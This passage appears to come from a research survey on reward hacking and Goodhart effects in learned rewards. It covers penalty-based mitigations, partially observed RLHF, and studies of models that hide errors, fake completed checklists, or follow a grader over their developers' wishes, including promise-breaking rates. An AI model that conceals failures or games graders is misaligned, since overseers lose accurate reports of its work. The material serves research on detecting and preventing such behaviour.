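The three plans fit this definition if the planner's random proposals count as the base policy. The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.23, and the average true value is 4.47. Keeping the best of four plans raises that average to 4.78, so it is not reward hacking, but keeping the best of fifteen is.

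Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward of any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits. Maximising that bound amounts to

$$\max_\pi\ \text{proxy return} - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where σ is the spread of the proxy under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², takes the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's frequency for each state and action, averages it over what the new policy does, and subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If training makes an action 50 times as common, the ratio counts as 50 in χ² but only as 3.9 in the KL divergence, so χ² is much harsher on behavior that was once rare.

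At the gate, the robot with the χ² penalty drops plan B, chooses plan A about 90% of the time and plan C about 10%, and averages 4.62. That is 0.16 better than the base policy, and the bound guaranteed an improvement of at least 0.09. With a KL penalty, no setting improves on the base policy by more than about 0.005, because the robot shifts to plan C too quickly as the penalty weakens.

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty compares. Chatbot developers usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions, but small changes can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time kept its actions close to the base policy's, but patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues detect that drift by comparing how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The table gives the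 true reward in four of their five environments. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
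| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | Not tested |

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of comparison are the same. In the pandemic simulation, even the χ² penalty recovered little of what training on the true reward achieved. The results also somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because the researchers report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who could measure that would have little need for a proxy. None of these tests involved a false belief. The pandemic proxy, for example, left out the political cost of some decisions.

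### Why the tails of the error matter

Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, and a search finds a plan that scores 10 points above average. If values and errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, we should expect 5 of those points to come from higher true value and 5 from error. Searching harder still finds better plans on average, but their true value rises only half as fast as their score.

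The result is very different if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under an exponential distribution. An extremely high score then almost certainly comes from an extreme error, and the plan's true value is probably ordinary.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the base policy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so it exceeds a million with probability one in a trillion. Another policy could produce errors that large with probability 5 in a million and otherwise behave the same. Its average score would be about 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the base policy would be only 0.00007. If the probability of an error above t were e^−t instead, a 10-point rise would need a divergence of at least 7.6.

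Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the proxy can rise without limit while the true value stays no better than the base policy's. But they also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent of each other, both are light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

They looked for heavy tails in two small open-source reward models, and most of the evidence suggested the tails were light. They also searched one model for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. They warn that later reward models could behave differently.

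The risk also depends on how a system optimises. Keeping the best of n answers can make any one answer at most n times as common, so this method can't exploit a one-in-a-trillion error without an enormous n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe failure possible under a KL penalty when rewards have *sub-Weibull* tails, which can be heavier than exponential but not as heavy as 1/t².

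The independence assumption is hard to justify when the error comes from a false belief. The error at the gate affects only plans that go through it, and those plans are bad for the same reason that she overrates them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) allows the size of the error to depend on the true value. In one of its heavy-tailed examples, optimising the score drives the true value towards zero, and faster when the tail is lighter. A light tail is therefore less reassuring when the error depends on the plan's true value.

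El-Mhamdi and Hoang come closest to modelling a false belief about dynamics. They simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has been showing. The proxy used a much slower rate of change than the true one. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, yet the system with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best available scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that one wrong assumption about dynamics can lead optimisation to a poor choice despite a high correlation.

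A single false belief usually causes a limited error, such as the 8 points for plan C. The error can grow if the learner stores the belief as a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly, as in the earlier three-state example of conflation.

### When optimisation is worse than doing nothing

A proxy can also go wrong by leaving something out, as the designer's reward leaves out the gardener's seedlings. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* builds on a theorem about an agent with limited resources that maximises a proxy covering only some of the features people care about. The agent eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could be used to raise the proxy instead.

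Whether this leaves people worse off depends on where they started. In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and resources limit the agent to points where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Maximising x gives a true value of about 4.25, which is worse than starting at x = y = 3 (worth 6) but better than starting at x = y = 2 (worth 4). Neth's condition for harm is that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that any world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one.

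*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. The paper compares two robots that act without this information. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to do so. The paper sets a safety threshold, V†, between the results of these two and calls performance below it catastrophic.

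Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the true reward when the agent maximises the best reward chosen without any information. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance a capable agent has of causing any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If V† is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001 and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, a safe proxy needs about 4 million bits of information. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons.

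The requirement is so large because any one safe outcome the designer identifies will probably be unachievable. The designer in effect has to list about a million alternatives.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy perfectly. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about similar ones, and that the rewards are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption about similar outcomes by letting whole groups share a reward, but the groups remain independent. The paper argues that this would help little, because similar outcomes tend to be out of reach together. That is plausible for some kinds of outcome, but the paper doesn't prove it in general.

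The paper also treats the proxy's error abstractly, and assumes that, for a given true reward, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. A reward learned from people will normally break that assumption, because it reflects their beliefs about the environment, which are partly based on the environment itself. The proxy could be safer than the theorem suggests if those beliefs are correct, or less safe if they are false.

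The same paper's more positive theorem, about agents with limited capabilities, shows only that some proxy, optimised to some level, gives better results than uninformed behavior, so the proxy a designer has may not do so.

### Checking the plans that optimisation would find

A designer who can get a few expert judgments could use them to correct the proxy before optimising it. In the three-plan example, judging plans that the planner proposes at random would be wasteful, since only one in a hundred is plan C. The designer would need to judge about 300 plans to have a 95% chance of seeing plan C at least once.

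Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose *envelope sampling* instead. Unlike Gong and Zhang's surrogate reward, their "surrogate" is any cheap stand-in for an expensive judgment, usually a language model acting as a judge. For each possible output, they calculate the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within a set distance of the judge's. They then sample outputs for experts to label, with each output's chance of selection proportional to that probability. This gives a rare output a good chance of being selected if a plausible error in the judge could make it common after training.

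Suppose the designer allows for errors of up to 8 points and plans to optimise strongly. Any of the three plans could then become the robot's top choice, so envelope sampling picks each about a third of the time. Eight draws are enough for a 95% chance of including plan C. More generally, if K overrated outputs share a small probability ε, ordinary sampling needs roughly 1/ε times as many labels as envelope sampling to find them all.

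Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. A stronger language model took the expert's place and labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the stronger model |
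|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, though the notes were hardly better than before training. In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. Optimising for the original judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers still left the rate above 33%, but using 256 envelope samples instead resulted in a rate of 2.1%. This test restricted the model to two answers per question so that the researchers could calculate the effect of training exactly.

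In both tests, the researchers used labels they treated as true to correct a language model's errors. If the person at the gate supplied the labels, envelope sampling would quickly show her plan C, but she would give it a 9 again unless she saw the robot try the gate and find it locked.

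## What happens when people cannot fully see or check the behaviour they judge?

People can be wrong about what an agent did even when they know exactly how its environment works. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball, when the hand was only in front of it. More videos from the same angle would not have corrected them. The bootstrapped learner from an earlier section would not have helped either, because it relies on people seeing where each clip ends.

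### Scoring what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what reinforcement learning from human feedback does in this situation. An agent follows a trajectory τ, and the person sees only part of it, O(τ). She forms a belief B, which gives the probability of each trajectory that could lie behind what she saw. Her score for τ is the return she expects under that belief:

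$$G_{obs}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

She then uses these scores to compare trajectories under the softmax model. A learner that assumes she saw everything will fit G_obs instead of G. Like Gong and Zhang's surrogate reward, G_obs mixes what she wants with what she believes, but here the belief is about what the agent has done.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver. It can now stop, try to install CUDA (a toolkit for running programs on the graphics chip) normally, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. The person sees only the log. The total return is 1 for stopping, 11 for a successful installation and −4 for a visible failure. A hidden failure gives −5, which is lower because the person dislikes concealment.

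If the log shows only the driver, the agent either stopped, or failed and hid the error. If she thinks these are equally likely, she scores the log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is better than the −4 she gives a visible failure. Hiding a failure therefore raises her score by 2 points, even though it makes the actual outcome 1 point worse.

The table gives the average return for each choice, first for that person and an installation that works half the time, then for a more suspicious person and an installation that rarely works.

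| | True return (works 50% of the time) | Apparent return (suspicion 50%) | True return (works 10% of the time) | Apparent return (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

"Suspicion" is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log shows only the driver. With unlimited comparisons, training picks the choice with the highest apparent return. In the first case, the agent hides its errors, although showing them is better. In the second, it attempts an installation that will probably fail, because stopping looks too much like a cover-up.

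### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two failures by how far the person's estimates are from the truth. Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy and J_obs(π) its average apparent return. The average overestimate and underestimate are

$$E^+(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(0,\, G_{obs} - G)\big], \qquad E^-(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(0,\, G - G_{obs})\big]$$

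Compared with a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best, a policy π shows

- **deceptive inflation** if $E^+(\pi) > E^+(\pi_{ref})$ and $J_{obs}(\pi) > J_{obs}(\pi_{ref})$, so the person overestimates it more and it looks better;
- **overjustification** if $E^-(\pi) < E^-(\pi_{ref})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{ref})$, so the person underestimates it less but it is actually worse.

Hiding errors in the first case is deceptive inflation. It leads to an average overestimate of 1.5 points, whereas showing the errors would lead to none. The doomed installation in the second case is overjustification. It removes an underestimate of 5.4 points but lowers the true return by 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with an advisor going over last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

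Their Theorem 4.5 says that if training picks a policy that isn't truly best, and no truly best policy looks as good to the person, then the chosen policy must show at least one of these failures. (The theorem assumes that each state always looks the same to her.) It follows from the identity

$$J_{obs}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

The chosen policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the chosen policy must involve more overestimation or less underestimation.

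These definitions do not refer to an intention to deceive. An agent could learn to discard error messages simply because runs without them scored higher, even if it had no representation of the person.

In the first case, training no longer favours hiding errors once the person puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5 in 6. But suspicion also penalises an agent that stops for good reasons. When the installation works only one time in ten, the right policy is to stop, yet no level of suspicion makes training pick it. A hidden attempt looks exactly like stopping if it fails and much better if it succeeds, so on average she always rates it above stopping. If she knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her average estimate would be correct, but Lang and colleagues regard that case as unrealistic.

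Too much or too little trust can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In their other main example, the log shows no message either when an installation succeeds or when the agent skips it. If the person is 90% sure that no message means success, the agent learns to skip the installation and let her assume it worked. If she is only 10% sure, it learns to print a long log that she doesn't want to read.

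### Correcting for what the person saw

A learner that knows B can fit the person's choices to the trajectories she had in mind. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated people in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, and the learner that knew B found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the answer.

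In the remaining version, the first case in the table, the corrected learner still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the feedback. Both are really worth 11, but if the person thinks the two kinds are equally likely, values of 16 with errors discarded and 6 without would produce the same choices. A learner that settled on those values would expect 5.5 from hiding errors and 1 from showing them.

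Theorem 5.2 describes everything that such feedback leaves open. Two return functions fit the same choices exactly when, apart from a constant, their difference D satisfies

$$\sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, D(\tau) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

In the example, D is +5 for one kind of success and −5 for the other. D must also be a difference that some reward function could produce, and sometimes only D = 0 qualifies. This happens in the silent installation example, where the corrected learner found the best policy at both levels of trust.

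Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues give an example where some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem would. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. Neither this guarantee nor Hong and colleagues' bound on reward errors covers cases where different rewards explain the same feedback.

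### What a learner has to know about the evaluator

Nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré therefore replace the belief over trajectories with a belief about *features*, the properties a person cares about, such as whether a program works. If $\lambda_f(\tau)$ is how strongly feature f is present in a trajectory, $\epsilon_f(o)$ is how strongly the person believes it is present in what she sees, and $w_f$ is how much she values it, then

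$$G(\tau) = \sum_f \lambda_f(\tau)\, w_f \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{feedback}(o) = \sum_f \epsilon_f(o)\, w_f$$

The same weights appear in both formulas, so a learner can work them out from the feedback and apply them to what really happened. To do that it needs a *human belief model*, which has four parts:

- the features that matter to the person;
- how strongly each feature is present in every possible trajectory;
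- how strongly she believes each one is present in everything she is shown;
- any restrictions on the weights she could have.

Suppose a reviewer values working code at 4 points and subtracts 6 for a security vulnerability. (The example is Lang and Forré's, with point values added here.) She reviews two programs that both work and both contain a vulnerability, but she notices the vulnerability in only one. She gives that program −2 and the other 4. The learner already knows from other programs that working code is worth 4.

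A learner that assumes the evaluator noticed every vulnerability sees that she gave two equally flawed programs very different scores. It fits both scores best by subtracting 3 points for a vulnerability, half the true penalty of 6. A learner that accounts for what she missed treats the 4 as her score for a program she thought was safe, and so recovers the full 6-point penalty.

If she had missed both vulnerabilities, the naive learner would have concluded that they don't matter. The learner with the belief model would have had no information about them, so even a reward function that favoured vulnerabilities would have fitted her feedback. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the feedback leaves no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the features of every possible trajectory can be built by adding, subtracting and scaling the combinations of features she believes she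 has seen. She can therefore miss some faults, but she must sometimes catch each kind.

The learner needs a lot of information to correct the reviewer's score, including that the second program has a vulnerability and that she didn't notice it. A developer who could supply all of this might be able to do much of her reviewing without her, but would still need her to say how much a vulnerability matters.

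### When one belief model covers another

Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down a person's true belief model, but they show that a different model will do if it *covers* the true one. A model covers the true one if, for any weights the true model allows, it has weights of its own that give every trajectory the same return and every observation the same score.

Suppose the reviewer thinks of vulnerabilities as a single feature, while the learner's model lists leaked passwords and unchecked inputs separately. The learner's model can represent hers by giving both a weight of −6, but the extra detail can add ambiguity. If she has only noticed leaked passwords, her single weight still applies to every vulnerability, whereas the learner's model leaves the weight for unchecked inputs undetermined. Requiring the two weights to be equal would remove this ambiguity.

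By Theorem 3.2, a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, but if it has none, it recovers the correct return. The paper's example is a hand pressing a button on a small grid, filmed from below so that the top and bottom rows look alike. A model that allows any reward for pressing can add a point in one layout and subtract it in the mirror image without changing the feedback. This ambiguity disappears once the model assumes that the person doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored.

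Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a language model to get a covering model in practice. One copy of the language model receives only what the person saw, and the learner fits weights on that copy's features to reproduce the person's feedback. Another copy receives the full record, and the learner applies the same weights to its features.

If the person lacked information, withholding it from the first copy may be enough. If she had the information but didn't understand it, the first copy has to misunderstand it too. Lang and Forré propose prompting the copy to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, since a model told to imitate someone's judgments may still represent the truth internally. They ran no experiments, so it is unknown whether such a model would cover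 a real evaluator's beliefs.

### Three faults that can look alike

Language models now use software tools to carry out long tasks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that inspecting everything they do has become expensive, so evaluators rely on partial evidence. When a model then produces work that looks better than it is, the rater, the reward model or the policy may be at fault.

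| Fault | In the software example | Do more comparisons of the same kind fix it? | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater is mistaken | She thinks the agent stopped, when it failed and hid the error | No | Show her the full record and ask again |
| The reward model is mistaken | She judges correctly, but the reward model learns to favor long logs | Often | Compare its scores with her judgments of new logs |
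| The policy aims at approval | The agent reports errors only where it has learned that a grader checks for them | Not reliably | Change what it has learned about the grader |

The faults can also occur together. For example, Wang and colleagues say that optimisation exploits traits such as a confident tone, which consistently won approval during training. Raters may have mistaken confidence for accuracy, or they may have correctly preferred accurate answers that happened to sound confident, from which the reward model wrongly learned to reward confidence. Replacing the raters with another language model doesn't remove the problem, because the reward then misses whatever that model misses. Automatic tests of the final answer also miss some faults, since a lucky guess with invented reasoning can pass.

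Lang and Forré collect several cases in which the problem comes from the rater's mistake. Besides the robot hand, they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models made answers and programs seem better than they were to people who had too little time or expertise to check them. In a study by Denison and colleagues, also from 2024, a model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge and made an unfinished checklist look complete. The evaluator was simulated. These cases show that deceptive inflation can happen in practice, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary training.

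A policy can also learn to exploit a reward model's errors. Researchers deliberately trained a model to do this and to hide it, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy so that others could practise detecting such behaviour. The copy shows that a model can have this objective, but not that ordinary training produces it.

### Siding with the grader

A policy that aims at approval is hard to identify from its behaviour, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers act the same way when the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models had learned about their graders. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it "believes" the grader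 rewards.

Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the copies then write code differently, the difference shows whether the grader's or the leadership's preference has more influence.

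The documents had to describe what both the grader and the user wanted. In early trials that described only one of them, models seemed to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to serve the user.

The main test used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to any authority the documents described. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four tests used throughout the study and mixed in the other two.

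Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
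| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify reports. The late version's honesty depended much more on what its documents said the grader rewarded. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version was more honest than the early one, so the training had not simply made the model more dishonest.

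The gaps are more informative than the percentages because the documents had side effects. Both sets made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. But the late version's 87% was close to its rate before it was trained on any documents.

Højmark and colleagues checked whether the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so been more likely to recall them. They found that neither these nor the other explanations they checked accounted for the change. They also tested the method on models whose tendencies they knew. In one coding test, a model that another group had trained to cheat on programming tasks favoured the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. But a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four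 tests. They attribute this to the way they trained that model, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method identifies what a model is following.

The trend also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Other models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of that model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than following the grader's preferences over the developers', since a model could represent the grader and still do what its developers want.

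The grader in the documents was an automated program with preferences the researchers invented, so none of this required a mistaken rater. Better-informed raters would remove the reward for hiding a failed installation, but that alone would not stop a model from learning to be honest only when it predicts that a grader will reward honesty.

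## What can an agent do with a reward that carries human bias?

A robot choosing a route with a biased learned reward can limit the damage by optimising that reward less hard. It can sometimes undo the damage by inferring the person's beliefs along with her objective. Both methods use only her feedback as evidence about what to do. Other methods also use a reward that a designer wrote, an account of what people expected that reward to achieve, or a conversation with the person about the facts.

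### Mixing in the designer's reward

Gong and Zhang's explicable agent combines the engineered reward, r_A, with the surrogate reward, weighted by λ. They tested it on four small maps where reaching a goal earns 100 points, falling into a pit loses 100 and each step loses 1. On two of the maps, a simulated person overestimates the danger of moving near the pit. On the other two, the robot can take an icy road or a sandy one, and the person expects the robot to slip on ice and cope well with sand. The robot actually handles ice well, but it easily gets stuck in the sand on one map and is only slowed by it on the other.

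They compared this mixed agent with three others. One maximised the designer's reward alone, and another maximised a reward learned from the person's preferences alone. The third used *policy shaping*, which learns a policy from each source and multiplies their action probabilities. The table gives each agent's average return under the designer's reward.

| Map | Designer's reward only | Preferences only | Policy shaping | Mixed |
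|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first layout (D1) | 97.46 | 74.51 | 93.91 | 95.53 |
| Pit, second layout (D2) | 95.65 | 23.28 | 95.55 | 94.07 |
| Ice, or sand that traps the robot (D3) | 94.47 | −50.76 | −178.76 | 96.80 |
| Ice, or sand that slows the robot (D4) | 93.27 | 26.52 | 90.11 | 92.37 |

On D3, the mixed agent took the icy road although the person expected the sandy one. On D4, it took the sandy road and scored about 1 point less than the agent that ignored her. Policy shaping failed on D3 because its two policies disagreed. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 10% and 90% and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the normalized product gives each action 50%.

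The other maps suggest that something besides the person's false belief contributed to the gap of almost 148 points on D3. On D1, D2 and D4, the behaviour the person expected would have reached the goal, yet the preference-only agent still did much worse than the mixed one. Gong and Zhang attribute this to sparse rewards. When the important rewards come late in a trip, preferences between short clips give a learner little help in working out which steps deserve credit. They also ran the mixed agent with a simulated person whose beliefs were correct, and it learned to behave like the agent that used only the designer's reward. They did not report how the preference-only agent did with that person, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from the false belief.

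The simulated person wanted exactly what the designer wanted, so ignoring her was nearly ideal on every map. Gong and Zhang also tuned λ by hand to values between 2.0 and 2.8, so the robot's apparent judgement about when to give way partly reflects their choices.

The mixed agent was reported as the most explicable on all four maps. But the paper defines the explicability score as a negative KL divergence, which can't be above 0, and most of the reported scores are above 70. They look like the return minus a divergence. If so, the mixed agent's divergences are 0.66, 1.97, 2.08 and 0.20. On every map, it would then have matched expectations better than the agent that used only the designer's reward. But the preference-only agent would have come closer on D3 and D4, with a divergence of 0.03 on each.

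### Braking on sleet

In Gong and Zhang's driving study with human participants, a simulated car is following another on a motorway when the car in front suddenly slows. In sleet, braking works badly and changing lane is safer. Fourteen people (a fifteenth failed an attention check) first rated the importance of speed, distance to the car in front, relative speed and staying in lane. The researchers combined these ratings into the "engineered" reward, so r_A came from ordinary participants rather than a designer. Twelve of the 14 then said they expected the brakes to slow the car effectively in sleet.

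The researchers trained three agents and showed the results to new participants, 11 of whom gave valid ratings from 1 to 10.

| Agent | What it does in sleet | Average rating | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Preferences only | Brakes and stays in lane | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Engineered reward only | Changes lane at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |

The preference-only car got dangerously close to the car in front. The mixed car did part of what people expected, then did what the road required. The mixed car's rating is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. A test across all three agents gave a p-value of 0.037, and the paper reports no tests between pairs. The mixed car's 1.7-point lead over the preference-only car is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the ratings as independent, below the usual threshold of about 2.

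Based on their importance ratings, participants should have liked the immediate lane change best. Gong and Zhang conclude that people disliked it because they overestimated the brakes. That is plausible, given the 12 out of 14. But people might also dislike a sudden swerve on a slippery road for its own sake, and the engineered reward had no feature for swerving. The ratings don't show whether people were mistaken about the road, like the person who fears the ledge, or wanted something the reward left out, like the gardener.

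### Limits in place of a weight

Instead of choosing λ, a designer could set limits and let the agent match expectations as closely as it can within them:

$$\max_\pi\ -D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_H) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[G_A] \ge G_{\min}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{danger}] \le d$$

Here $G_A$ is the return under the designer's reward, and the designer chooses $G_{\min}$ and $d$. Researchers call a problem with such limits a *constrained Markov decision process*. This one is harder than usual because the limits apply to the true dynamics, while the expectations come from the person's model. If the robot learns by trial and error in the real world, the limits must also hold during learning.

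On the ledge map, the ledge returns 8 and the detour 4 under the designer's reward. A floor of 7 on the average return forces the robot to take the ledge on at least three trips in four, whoever is watching. Indulging a false belief can therefore lower the average return by at most 1 point per trip. No value of λ guarantees that in advance for every observer. The limits protect only what the designer thought to measure, so the gardener still loses seedlings on at least three trips in four.

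### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer's reward also comes from a person with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it. If the robot takes the reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

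Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $\tilde M$ the environment she wrote them for, and $\tilde\phi$ the features of the behaviour those weights produce there, such as the amount of grass crossed. If her true weights are w, that behaviour is really worth $w^\top\tilde\phi$ to her. The robot then infers

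$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

P(w) is the robot's prior, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so the formula is another softmax choice model. Computing this sum exactly requires solving a planning problem for each possible reward. One approximation is to work out how the robot would behave in $\tilde M$ under Alice's reward, pretend that she gave β demonstrations of that behaviour, and apply an ordinary method for learning from demonstrations.

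Suppose a designer wrote the ledge reward for a map without plants. No seedlings are crushed there, so $\tilde\phi$ contains none, and the written reward gives no information about how bad crushing them would be. When the robot arrives in the gardener's garden, its beliefs about the damage still match its prior, for instance an 80% chance that crossing does no damage and a 20% chance that it does 11 points of damage. The expected value of crossing is then 8 − 2.2 = 5.8, so a robot that maximises its expected reward still crosses.

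Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make their robot plan cautiously. It draws several candidate rewards from its posterior and picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward. The ledge's worst case is −3 and the detour's is 4, so the robot takes the detour.

A worst-case rule needs a reference point. If every reward is measured relative to one plan, that plan scores 0 under every candidate reward, so the robot chooses it unless another plan beats it under all of them. Of the reference points tested, typical behaviour in the original environment worked best. Taking the worst candidate separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for the whole trip, probably because no single candidate in a small sample gave a low reward to every kind of terrain.

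In simulated grids, these robots mostly avoided lava that robots that took their reward literally drove into. They also did better in a test of reward hacking, in which one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The original environment gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements per tile and no lava detector. It still did well when Alice's reward used those measurements directly. When her reward used the output of a terrain classifier, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

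Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same caution would make the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as lava. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

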